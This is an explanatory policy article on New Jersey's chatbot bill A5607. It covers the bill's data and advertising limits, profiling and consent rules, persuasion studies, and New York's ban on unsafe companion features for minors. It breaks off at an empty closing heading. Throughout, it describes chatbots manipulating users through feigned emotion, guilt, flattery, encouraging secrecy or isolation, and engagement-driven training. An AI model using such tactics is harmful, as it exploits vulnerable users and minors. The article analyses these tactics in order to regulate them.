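# Manipulative design bans and monthly risk assessments in New Jersey's chatbot bill A5607

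## What is A5607, and how far has it got?

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 is a proposed state law on chatbots, programs that converse with people. It would limit what companies may do with users' conversations and other personal data. Companies could not sell records of the conversations, and could keep them for more than two years only if the law required it. They would have to assess their chatbots monthly for risks of harm to users, and reduce those risks under rules that the state's Attorney General would write. The bill would also class a chatbot as a product, which would make it easier for an injured user to sue, and set a penalty of $5,000 for each violation. As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law and was still before a committee of the Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature.

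### Progress through the Legislature

Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen sponsor the bill, with Anthony Angelozzi as co-sponsor. It entered the Assembly on 5 October 2026. On 19 October, the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee approved it with five votes for, one against and one abstention. It then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which handles bills that affect the state's finances. It was still there on 17 November, according to Giella's *Newsweek* report, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026). There seems to have been no vote or amendment since.

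The full Assembly has not yet voted on A5607, although the one-line description attached to an Insider NJ article about the hearing refers to "the Assembly" passing it. The Appropriations Committee can release the bill as it stands, amend it first, or take no action. If the committee releases it, the bill must pass the full Assembly and then the Senate before Governor Mikie Sherrill signs or vetoes it. The current legislative session covers 2026 and 2027, so the sponsors have time.

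Sponsors in New Jersey often file the same bill in both chambers, so that the Senate can start work before the Assembly has finished. A5607 appears to have no Senate counterpart. LegiScan's *NJ S4474* (2026) pairs S4474, a Senate bill that also concerns chatbots, with a different Assembly bill, A5272, on safety requirements for operators of AI companions. Two more New Jersey bills address related issues. Sweeney is also a sponsor of the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 4732* (2026), which would only require operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. A5090, from May 2026, would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, with a defense for companies that made reasonable efforts.

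### The hearing of 19 October

*Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026), published by Insider NJ, is the fullest press account of the committee's session. Danielsen, a Democrat, sponsors the bill and chairs the committee, so its approval there is weak evidence of how it would fare elsewhere. He told members that the bill "takes all reasonable care" to protect the chatbot user by making the chatbot a product. That wording is odd because, as Giella describes the bill, a provider could be liable for an injury even after exercising all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot.

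Two witnesses spoke for groups that back the bill. Beverly Brown Ruggia, whom Pizarro identifies with both the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey Citizen Action, said that chatbots affect people of all ages, that the public cannot rely on promises from the heads of technology companies, and that the bill is "the right approach." Kara Williams spoke for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group founded in 1994 that does research, advocacy and litigation. In EPIC's account of the hearing, Williams said that the bill would "limit chatbot providers' ability to continue exploiting users' personal data," and gave equal weight to the bill's liability rules.

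EPIC also sent written testimony, which Giella quotes. In it, EPIC links chatbots to harms including suicide, violence, sexual exploitation, financial scams, depression and unhealthy emotional attachment, and says one-third of adults have used a chatbot. That figure looks low for New Jersey. In a 2025 Rutgers University study that Giella cites, 57 percent of the state's residents had used ChatGPT at least once, and 59 percent favored strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks. EPIC supports strong liability because it believes the large chatbot companies "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits," as quoted in Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants "Accountable" Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* EPIC is not a neutral witness, since it helped write the text from which A5607 derives.

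Pizarro reports less of what the doubters said. Paul Kanitra, a Republican, spoke of cavemen who had failed to discover fire and now wanted to stomp it out, and then abstained. Antwan McClellan, also a Republican, opposed the bill; the article gives no reason. Carol Murphy, a Democrat, voted yes for the time being but admitted to "certain reservations," which the article does not specify. When the committee voted, questions remained about the bill's effectiveness, including how far it would reach beyond New Jersey. The 5–1–1 result is not strong evidence that the committee examined the bill in detail.

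### The official statement and the model bill

The operative text of a printed New Jersey bill is easy to confuse with the statement that follows it. The operative text is the numbered sections after the enacting clause, and only that text becomes law. The statement explains the bill in ordinary prose. A court would apply the operative text, and might consult the statement for evidence of what legislators meant where the text was unclear.

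Pizarro reprints A5607's official statement in full. The statement outlines the bill well but is a poor guide to its details. For instance, the bill would bar providers from "processing a user's chat log or personal data under certain circumstances," but the statement does not specify those circumstances or define a chatbot or a provider.

A5607 follows a published template, which narrows these gaps. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns for children's safety online, issued the template on 22 January 2026. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation, Williams of EPIC and Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay wrote it. EPIC's press release announcing it, *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026), counted more than 70 endorsing organizations, including labor unions, parents' groups and at least one group concerned with AI safety. Vermont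 was the first state where a legislator introduced it. By the time Representative Valerie Foushee brought a version to Congress as H.R. 9619, legislators in seven states had introduced it, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*. Some legislators took only part of it. An Illinois bill, H.B. 5044, uses just the section on liability, as EPIC (2026) explained when Williams testified for the bill.

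Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, compare chatbots to products whose makers must answer for the harm they do, such as a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to deploy. They meant their model bill to protect all users and cover all chatbots. They write that children are especially vulnerable, but that recent lawsuits show devastating harm to adults too. Some other laws focus on minors or on one kind of chatbot. California's SB 243 and New York's AI Companion Models Law, for example, focus on companion chatbots, which offer users a social or emotional relationship.

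The model bill exists in two versions, and the difference matters for reading A5607. The January text would require a provider to assess its chatbot every month for "risks of harm to users," bar it from profiling a user's personality and behavior beyond what the user's request required, and let it keep chat logs for up to ten years. In June 2026 Winters and colleagues replaced the general phrase about harm with named harms, including suicide attempts, emotional dependence and compulsive use, and dropped the monthly interval for assessments. They also rewrote the profiling rule to address emotional characteristics and vulnerabilities, and cut the limit on keeping chat logs to five years.

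A5607 came nearly four months after that revision, but its official statement matches the January version on almost every point where the two versions differ. Both include the monthly assessment, the general "risks of harm," and profiling by "personality or behavioral characteristics." The current model bill therefore differs from what New Jersey is considering on several points, and the January text is a closer guide. A5607 is not a straight copy of the January text, though. Its two-year limit on keeping chat logs is stricter than the limit in either version.

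### Who and what the bill covers

Both versions of the model bill define the main terms the same way. A chatbot is any "artificial intelligence, algorithmic, or automated system" that generates text, audio, images or video in a way that simulates conversation or other interactions between people. The words "algorithmic" and "automated" extend the definition beyond modern AI. A scripted bot with fixed replies would seem to count if it imitates a conversation, while a search box that returns only a list of links probably would not. The definition applies regardless of the chatbot's purpose. Giella reports that A5607 is similarly broad and would cover customer service, productivity and other general-purpose chatbots.

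A chatbot provider is "any person creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot," and "person" in a statute normally includes a company. This definition is easy to apply to a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, because one company both creates the chatbot and offers it to the public.

It can be harder to tell who counts as a provider of a companion app. Suppose a small firm builds an artificial friend on a language model that it rents from a larger company. The small firm is plainly a provider, but the definition does not settle whether the larger company is one too. The larger company might argue that it is not, because Winters and colleagues define a "model" separately, as the system underlying a chatbot, and put the duties on those who create or make available the chatbot itself. One could also argue that whoever makes the model helps create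 the chatbot.

The term "provider" is broad enough to include a retailer that buys a chatbot from a vendor and puts it on its website to answer questions about deliveries. The vendor is a provider because it created the chatbot, and the retailer is one because it makes the chatbot available. Giella likewise writes that A5607 would apply to businesses that distribute chatbots or otherwise make them available, as well as to developers. The model bill has no exemption for small businesses. If A5607 has none either, a furniture store with a chat window would have to complete the same monthly assessment as OpenAI.

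The bill defines "user" as "any natural person, regardless of age," which excludes companies. The definition does not require the person to live in New Jersey or even be there, which may partly explain why people at the hearing were puzzled about the bill's geographic scope.

The two remaining terms, chat log and personal data, overlap. If someone tells a companion app about a divorce and sends it a photograph, the message and the photograph are input data, the model bill's term for anything a user provides to a chatbot. The app's reply is an output. A chat log includes the input, the output and any record of either, so even a single saved exchange is a chat log.

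Personal data is any information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person or that person's device. It includes the message about the divorce, if that message is stored in a named account, and an inference the company draws from it, such as a note that this user is lonely. It also includes information that never passed through the chatbot, such as the retailer's record of what a customer bought last year. Winters and colleagues exclude publicly available information and data that a company has properly de-identified, but they don't count biometric data or posts that a user restricted to a chosen audience as public.

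These distinctions matter in A5607 because its limits do not all cover the same data. According to the official statement, the ban on selling applies to chat logs. A separate rule covers only personal data from outside the conversation. A provider could use that data to shape a chatbot's replies only if the user had consented and had made an express request that required it. The retailer's bot could still read what a customer types about a late sofa, but the second rule would apply if it used the customer's purchase history to answer.

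### The word "manipulative"

Pizarro, a reporter, describes A5607 as an attempt to regulate providers "against manipulative pattern matching behaviors." Neither "manipulative" nor "pattern matching" appears in the official statement, where the bill "establishes content and data privacy requirements for chatbot providers." The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* also uses this drier wording. The closest concept to pattern matching in the statement is profiling, which means sorting users by personality or behavior.

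Pizarro had some basis for the idea, however. In the introduction to the model bill, Winters and colleagues write that it restricts the use of personal data to curb "dangerous and manipulative companion-like features," and Williams, launching the bill in January, accused chatbot providers of exploiting personal data to manipulate people. They want to reduce manipulation, mainly by restricting what providers do with data. A5607's official statement lists things a provider may not do with users' data, but it contains no general ban on manipulating users.

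## Which manipulative practices would the bill prohibit?

The official statement lists seven prohibitions but gives almost no detail on two of them, which concern how a provider may process chat logs and personal data. Giella says these two cover advertising, training, profiling and children's data. The January model bill gives the details, though the New Jersey sponsors may have changed some of them.

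### Personal data from outside the chat

The first prohibition would bar a provider from using personal data from outside the conversation unless the user has both made an express request that requires the data and given affirmative consent, which means a clear and specific agreement to a separate request for consent. If a user asks for the nearest pharmacy, her request requires her location, but the provider would still need her consent to use it. If she has only agreed to "personalized answers", the provider could not use her browsing history, because she has not made a request that requires it.

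The rule would hinder a kind of manipulation that users can hardly notice. Suppose one company runs both a social network and a chatbot, and its records show that a user lingers over posts about dieting late at night. The chatbot could use those records to bring up her weight when she is most receptive, without her knowing why. The rule would limit the chatbot to using what she had told it.

Winters and colleagues do not confine input data to the current conversation, so a chatbot with a memory could draw on things a user typed months earlier in a different one. It is less clear whether input data includes the company's own conclusions about her. A stored note that she is "easily discouraged" looks like outside data, because she never provided it. If so, a provider would need a request and consent for its chatbot to remember people through such notes, but not through their original messages.

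Under the bill's definitions, a chatbot's earlier replies are not input data, and in a named account they are probably personal data. Read literally, the bill would require a provider to get consent before the chatbot could take its own last answer into account. A court is unlikely to read the rule that way, and the Legislature could fix the problem by changing a few words.

### Advertising based on chats

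The model bill would bar a provider from processing a chat log, even with the user's consent, to decide whether to show the user an ad, what to advertise, or how to customize the ad and its presentation. People confide in chatbots, and an advertiser who can reach someone minutes after she mentions a missed rent payment has an unusual advantage over her. Because the ban covers the decision whether to show an ad, it would restrict the timing of ads as well as their content.

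The introduction to Winters and colleagues' model bill cites a change at Meta as an example of a harmful practice. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalize the ads and other content they see, starting on 16 December. It presented this as an extension of what Facebook and Instagram already did with people's activity, and promised to notify users several weeks ahead. The model bill was published five weeks after the change took effect.

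If A5607 follows the model bill, Meta could not use a New Jersey user's conversation with its chatbot to choose the ads in her Instagram feed, because the advertising ban applies wherever an ad appears. Meta's announcement also covered ordinary posts and reels. The ban would not apply to those unless someone had paid Meta to show them, and only the limits on profiling might cover the unpaid ones.

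ChatGPT would need larger changes. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company matches ads with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads. If a user turns personalization off, OpenAI still selects ads based on the context of the current chat. Its guidance on ad selection lists the conversation's "intent" among the signals it considers. All of this involves processing a chat log, so under the model bill's wording, even ads shown with personalization turned off would be unlawful.

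OpenAI labels the ads in ChatGPT, places them below the reply, and says they do not influence the answer. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks but never the chats, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. OpenAI also argues that ads help pay for its free and low-cost plans, so a ban could do the most harm to people who cannot afford a subscription. Search engines have also long matched ads to what people type, and few would call that manipulation.

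On the other hand, people tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box. A company that earns more when a conversation turns to products has a reason to let that happen, and it could withdraw a promise to keep ads separate from answers. The ban would remove much of that incentive. This argument is more convincing for conversations with a companion chatbot than for a question about running shoes, but the model bill treats the two alike.

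The advertising ban also has gaps. A provider could still show everyone the same ad. It could apparently also choose ads based on a customer's past purchases, because the rule on outside data covers only chatbot outputs, and an ad below a reply may not count as an output. The model bill defines an advertisement as content the provider displays in exchange for money or other value from the brand. A companion app that urges a lonely user to buy its own premium subscription gets nothing from another company, so the ban would probably not apply.

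### Profiling

The January text restricts both creating and using profiles of a person's personality or behavior. For A5607, the official statement confirms only the limit on using them. That limit would matter most where a company already had profiles, perhaps built before the law took effect.

A company that profiles its users can exploit their weaknesses systematically. If its records separate users who give in when asked twice from those who get annoyed, its chatbot can press the first group and leave the second alone. Without profiles, the chatbot would have to treat all users the same way or work out during each conversation how far it could push.

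New Jersey's choice of the older wording could matter because a provider could argue that a note recording a user's loneliness describes a feeling rather than personality or behavior. Winters and colleagues closed that gap in June by rewriting the rule around "emotional profiling," which clearly covers loneliness. But the newer wording may miss some of what the older wording catches, such as a label for people who spend impulsively. The June wording looks better suited to preventing manipulation by companion chatbots, whose users often come for comfort.

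Both versions allow profiling that is necessary to fulfill an express request, and companion apps could exploit that. A user who tells an artificial friend "get to know me" has arguably asked for a profile. The provider could use the profile to fulfill that request, but using it to sell her something would go beyond it. The same profile might serve both purposes, and an outsider would struggle to tell which one had shaped a given reply.

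The limit might also rule out some harmless help. EPIC describes its target as "extensive harmful profiling," but the January text does not require harm. If a tutoring chatbot detected that a student gives up quickly and adjusted her exercises, its provider would need to show that the classification was necessary to the tutoring she had asked for. Winters and colleagues exempt the processing of chat logs for user safety, so a provider could still look for signs that someone was suicidal.

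### Selling and keeping chat logs

A provider could not sell a user's chat log. The model bill defines selling broadly, to include exchanging data for anything of value or making the data, or the use of it, available to a third party. A company that kept the logs to itself but let advertisers target people who had discussed debt might therefore be selling the use of those logs. The definition leaves out contractors who process data for the provider, information a user has deliberately made public, and disclosures the user directs and consents to.

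The ban on selling chat logs would keep intimate conversations away from people with a reason to exploit them, such as a predatory lender or a fraudster posing as a customer. It does not cover personal data in general, although the model bill's definition of selling mentions both. A data broker might offer to buy a list of users who seem short of money, with no quotations from their chats. The provider could say that the list was only an inference, and an opponent could reply that it was a "record of the input data" and so part of a chat log. The limit on using profiles might also block the sale, but only if being short of money is a behavioral characteristic.

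A5607's two-year limit on keeping chat logs would have a smaller effect on manipulation. It would stop a provider from using a confession someone made three years ago, but the provider could keep recent messages, which are usually more useful for manipulation. The model bill also does not say when the two years begin, which matters for companion apps, where one conversation can run for years. Some users would dislike the limit because their chatbot could lose its record of their first conversations.

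Users could also download their chat logs at any time, and a provider could not retaliate against them for doing so. Manipulation that builds up over months is hard to recognize in a single conversation. With the full log, a user or a relative could see how often a chatbot had discouraged the user from seeing friends. In June, Winters and colleagues extended this right to the personal data a provider keeps, which would let users read the company's notes about them. A5607's official statement mentions only chat logs.

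### Training on users' conversations

Winters and colleagues define training as using input data to adjust or modify a model. They would let a provider train on an adult's data only with affirmative consent. Training can produce manipulation that nobody planned. If a company rewards a model for replies after which users stayed longest, the model becomes more likely to produce similar replies, including flattering or guilt-inducing ones. Requiring consent would leave the company with fewer conversations to train on.

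But training a model on data from users who agreed affects its replies to everyone, including users who refused. The model bill's definition of training also covers only what users provide to the chatbot, so it might not apply to a company that adjusted its model using the length of each session rather than anyone's messages.

The distinction also affects Meta. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records that Facebook added "developing and improving AI at Meta" to its purposes for using posts, comments and interactions with its AI. Under the model bill, Meta would need consent to train on what people tell its chatbot. The training rule would probably not cover ordinary Facebook posts, because they are not input to a chatbot.

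A provider could not punish people for refusing to let it train on their chats. The model bill's examples of retaliation include denying a service, charging a different price and lowering quality. That would apparently rule out a discount for users who agreed, since those who refused would pay more. OpenAI already makes a similar offer for advertising, letting people on the free plan opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages. The same offer for training would be unlawful under the model bill, but the ad offer could continue because the protection against retaliation doesn't cover refusals about advertising.

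The model bill also exempts testing for risks of harm and changing a model to address them. Without that exemption, a provider that found its chatbot encouraging self-harm might need users' permission to learn from the conversations where this happened.

### Children and teenagers

The rules for minors are stricter. If a provider knew or should have known that a user was under a certain age, it would need a parent's affirmative consent before processing the child's chat log or personal data. Winters and colleagues let each state set that age at 13 or 18, and A5607's official statement does not give New Jersey's choice. For training, they set the age at 18 with no exception for parental consent, so a parent could let a 15-year-old use a chatbot but could not let the company train on the conversation.

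"Processing" includes using, storing and analyzing data, and a chatbot can't reply to a message without using the data in it. The parental rule would therefore require consent before a child could use the chatbot. If New Jersey set the age at 13, the change might be modest, because the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act already requires parental consent in many cases below that age. If it set the age at 18, the rule would also affect high school students who ask a chatbot for help with an essay.

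Like the other data rules, this one would reduce what a company can learn about a young person's insecurities and use against them. It depends on whether the provider should have known from "objective circumstances" that the user is a minor. A user who mentions ninth grade and her mother's curfew has probably revealed enough for the provider to know she is a minor, but a user who never mentions school or family may not have. The model bill does not require providers to check users' ages, but a cautious company might start checking to avoid disputes about what it should have known.

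### Consent and dark patterns

Several of these rules would be easy to evade if an ordinary "I agree" button were enough, so the model bill sets conditions on how providers ask for consent. The request must stand alone, describe the practice in easy language, be usable by people with disabilities, and appear in every language in which the provider offers the chatbot. Refusing must be at least as prominent as agreeing and take no more steps. Accepting general terms of use, closing a notice, or continuing to use the chatbot does not count as consent. An email like Meta's, announcing a change that will take effect unless the user leaves, would not be enough.

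Consent is also invalid if the provider obtained it through a false or misleading statement or a dark pattern. Winters and colleagues count a user interface as a dark pattern if its design substantially weakens people's ability to choose for themselves. Their definition also covers anything that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, calls a dark pattern. A simple example is a bright "Yes" button beside a faint gray "Not now". The definition depends on the interface's effect, so a company could not escape it by saying that it meant no harm. The company's own tests, showing how many more people agreed after a redesign, could be strong evidence against it.

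Chatbots can apply pressure in ways that a button cannot. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a user, "I want to remember everything about us, but they won't let me unless you say yes," and she agrees. Her consent would probably be invalid because the request came mid-conversation and not as a separate disclosure. The statement was also misleading if refusing would not have affected the chatbot's memory. A provider might instead show a neutral form after the chatbot had spent a week praising people who share their data. It is less clear whether that praise was part of the "user interface", and a court might have to decide.

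The model bill does not limit how often a provider may ask for consent. A user who refused on Monday could see the same well-designed request on Tuesday, unless a court treated the repetition as a dark pattern. The bill also does not ban dark patterns in general. The term appears only in the definitions, which make consent obtained through dark patterns invalid, so an interface that makes it difficult to cancel a subscription would not break this rule.

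### A user who mentions loneliness and debt

Suppose an adult in Trenton tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has felt lonely since moving there and owes $9,000 on her credit cards. The January model text, combined with A5607's two-year limit, would treat the provider's possible next steps as follows.

| Later use of the conversation | Lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a budget and some local clubs | Yes | The chatbot uses only what she typed |
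| Mention the debt a month later, when she asks about vacations | Yes | Her earlier messages are still input data |
| Test whether the chatbot responds safely to people worried about debt | Yes | Safety testing does not count as training |
| Combine it with her bank records to draw up a repayment plan she requested | With her consent | The request requires outside data |
| Train a model on it | With her consent | The provider could not penalize a refusal |
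| Send it to a credit counselor at her direction | With her consent | A disclosure she directs is not a sale |
| Use it to pick an ad for a consolidation loan | No | Consent does not lift the advertising ban |
| Label her an impulsive spender and time offers accordingly | No | This profiling goes beyond her request |
| Sell it to a lender | No | The ban on selling covers chat logs |
| Keep it for a third year | No | An exception applies if the law requires it |

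Some uses are harder to classify. The provider might tag her account "lonely" and have the chatbot speak more affectionately to get her to visit more often. A5607's older wording on profiling might not cover the tag, because "lonely" describes a mood. If the chatbot based its affectionate replies directly on her messages, the provider could also argue that it used no profile.

If she were 16 and her state had set the age for parental consent at 18, the provider would need a parent's consent even to suggest a budget, provided that it knew or should have known her age. It could not train on the conversation under any circumstances.

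### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

The data rules are based on the premise that companies are less able to manipulate people they know less about. Researchers have tested part of this premise by giving an AI model facts about some people but not others, then measuring how much each group's opinions changed.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. The researchers also used topics that people tended to feel more or less strongly about.

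When GPT-4 had the personal facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4 percent of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Participants' odds of moving toward their opponent's view were 81.2 percent higher than in debates between people without such facts (95 percent confidence interval, 26.0 to 160.7 percent). Without the facts, GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage over humans. These results support the premise, since a few ordinary details seemed to help. But the 81.2 percent figure compares GPT-4 with the facts to humans without them, so it does not measure how much the facts added to GPT-4's own persuasiveness. The wide interval also leaves the size of the advantage uncertain.

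A much larger study found a smaller effect from personalization. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, testing 19 language models on 707 political issues. Personalizing the conversation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. These methods worked largely by getting the models to offer more factual claims, and the claims became less accurate as persuasion rose. A company could use either method without knowing anything about the user.

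The type of data may explain some of the disagreement. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny, Vaid and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to write messages for people with particular psychological profiles, including personality traits. Across studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were more influential than unmatched ones, for both consumer products and political appeals. Such tailoring is closer to the profiling A5607 would restrict than tailoring based on demographic facts. But the samples were far smaller than Hackenburg and colleagues', so the result deserves less weight as an estimate of the effect's size.

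The experiments suggest that keeping outside data from a chatbot would make its arguments only slightly less convincing. But they are an imperfect test of A5607 because they mostly measured opinions after a brief encounter, while a companion chatbot may talk to the same person every day for a year. The models tested were also much weaker than those available in late 2026, which may make better use of personal details.

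These experiments also differ from the way companies use data. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so they measured how much personal data improves a message, but not how much it helps a company choose whom to send it to. A lender that knows who missed a payment last night can do well with a mediocre message because it is reaching people who are desperate for money. The bans on chat-based advertising and on selling chat logs would make those people harder to find, and may hinder manipulation more than the rule on outside data would.

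## Which manipulative behaviors would stay legal?

A5607 would leave most manipulative conversation legal, because its listed prohibitions concern data. Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies, "Already? I get so lonely when you go." The reply uses only her last message, contains no advertising and needs no profile, so none of the seven prohibitions in the official statement would apply. They also would not apply if the chatbot flattered her, claimed to be conscious, or told her that her friends would never understand her as well as it does.

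The bill's operative text could contain a rule missing from the statement Pizarro reprints, but Giella's account of the bill doesn't mention a ban of this kind either. The closest rule in that account prohibits presenting a chatbot's replies as professional advice, which limits claims about qualifications but doesn't limit attempts to keep someone talking.

The data rules would matter more if a company tailored its pressure to individual users. The limit on profiling might apply if the company used profiles to find users who feel guilty easily and aimed the lonely goodbye at them, but it would not apply if the company wrote the same goodbye into the chatbot's instructions for everyone. Uniform pressure can work well. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model's training and instructions affected its persuasiveness far more than personal details did.

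### New York's twelve banned features

New York has banned specific chatbot behaviors for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, nine days after the hearing in Trenton, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to users under 18. The examples below are invented.

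| What the chatbot may not do with a minor | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or feels human emotions | "I cried after you left" |
| State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure | "I'm your best friend" |
| Frame replies as its own opinions or emotional appeals | "Stay a bit longer, for me" |
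| Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy | Calling a weak essay brilliant |
| Bring up the user's emotions unprompted | Asking about loneliness during algebra homework |
| Use health or personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Mentioning last week's breakup |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | "There's a real mind in here" |
| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the Attorney General identifies | Depends on future regulations |
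| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Tips for hiding skipped meals |
| Encourage secrecy about the chats, isolation, or avoiding help | "Don't tell your mom about us" |
| Put user engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Prolonging a dangerous role-play |
| Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material | An explicit story |

The lonely goodbye would probably break two of these rules, since it expresses a human emotion and makes an emotional appeal.

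Despite its title, the bill applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses," not only to companion apps. That description fits ChatGPT and Claude. The bill exempts customer-service chatbots and tools for research or technical help, but only if they cannot respond on other subjects. A furniture store's chatbot would lose its exemption if it could also discuss a customer's divorce. Systems that a business uses internally are also exempt.

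New York's Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law applies only when the user is physically in New York, which settles a question that puzzled New Jersey's committee. It would protect a teenager from Jersey City during a school trip to Manhattan, but not after the teenager returned to New Jersey.

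### Would the ban block useful replies?

A law that names the banned behaviors lets the Attorney General act before anyone is hurt, and a company can test for many of those behaviors by reading transcripts. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, calling New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country." Common Sense Media campaigned for the law, and its fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), describes the bill as written in partnership with Attorney General Letitia James, whose office will enforce it.

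Some of the rules would also prohibit helpful replies, however. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about her peanut allergy and asks for a cookie recipe a week later. If the chatbot leaves out the peanuts because of what she told it, it has used health information from a previous session. A history student could not interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln, because the chatbot would be playing a human character. If a user asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, the chatbot could compare them but might break the law by adding "I prefer the second."

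Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. Gluck questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." The law does not define flattery, for instance, and "nice work" could be flattery or ordinary encouragement.

The Attorney General is unlikely to pursue anyone over a cookie recipe, and can issue rules that clarify the wording. But a company facing $25,000 per violation may not want to rely on the Attorney General's restraint. Language models vary their replies, so no developer can guarantee that one will never overpraise a bad poem. A single lapse might count as a violation because the law covers features that generate forbidden replies "at any point" in an interaction, though the company could argue that a stray compliment is not a design feature.

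The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, objected more broadly while the bill was pending. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier version, the council complained that the list prohibited standard, beneficial behavior. It also said the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That overstates what the signed text requires, since minors can still use a chatbot without the twelve features. A small company might still find it cheaper to turn teenagers away than to build and test a second version for them.

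California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar worry when he vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from users under 18 unless the company could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in harmful conversations. He thought the bill might keep children from using AI at all. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge agreed in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that such an outcome "could unjustly restrict kids' free expression." New York does not require such a broad guarantee, but its list covers more of ordinary conversation.

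### Age checks for adults

New York's ban would affect adults too, because a company could offer the twelve features only to users it has confirmed are adults. An adult who declines to prove her age would get the restricted chatbot, even if she wants one that remembers her illness or plays a character.

Until the Attorney General's rules on age checks apply, a company can't accept a user's word that she is an adult, although it can accept her word that she is a minor. It must offer more than one way to check, including one that requires no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must then delete the information immediately, unless another law requires the company to keep it. LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have only about two months to prepare between the signing and the start date.

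These age checks fit poorly with A5607's aim of limiting the personal data that companies hold. Even if companies delete the data promptly, users have to trust them or their contractors with a face scan or a document. A5607's parental consent rule might also lead to some age checks, but adults would not have to pass one to get the full version of a chatbot.

### Features that create emotional dependence

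To protect minors, the June 2026 model bill by Winters and colleagues instead names the results that a chatbot must not risk. A provider would have to disable any "design feature or setting" that creates an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence, compulsive use, or a "covered harm." Covered harms are death, a suicide attempt, and a psychiatric emergency that requires urgent treatment. The duty would apply if the provider knew or should have known that the user was under 18. The Attorney General would write rules prohibiting particular features.

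Under the model bill, a user is emotionally dependent if her behavior or statements indicate that she relies on the chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or social connection. She might say so, or become distressed at the prospect of losing access. Compulsive use means persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects a major part of life, such as sleeping, learning or socializing.

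This rule could cover manipulative designs that a list of banned features would miss. If a companion app ended every session on a cliffhanger and teenagers stayed up until 3 a.m. to find out what happened next, a regulator could act without a specific ban on cliffhangers. The simulated Lincoln and the peanut-free cookies would probably stay legal.

This rule would be harder to enforce, though. A regulator would have to show that the feature created the risk, and some teenagers use a chatbot heavily because they were already lonely. A habit of flattery that a model picked up in training also may not count as a "design feature or setting," whereas a memory function or a choice of personalities fits that phrase more easily. Users could not sue over a breach, because the model bill limits such suits to its sections on data and transparency. The Attorney General, district attorneys and municipalities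 would enforce the rule.

A5607's official statement includes no duty to disable features. The Appropriations Committee could add the model bill's version, but that would protect only minors.

### New Jersey's companion bill

A separate New Jersey bill, A5272, would set safety requirements for operators of AI companions. It was introduced in the Assembly on 15 June 2026 and referred to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. *A 5272* (2026), on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, shows no later action. Unlike A5607, A5272 has a Senate counterpart, S4474.

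A5272 looks narrower than A5607 because its title refers only to companions. The title doesn't specify what their operators would have to do. "Safety requirements" might include limits on guilt or feigned affection, but the phrase could equally describe a bill about crisis hotlines. The title alone is no reason to expect a New Jersey version of New York's list.

### How A5607 could reach behaviors it does not name

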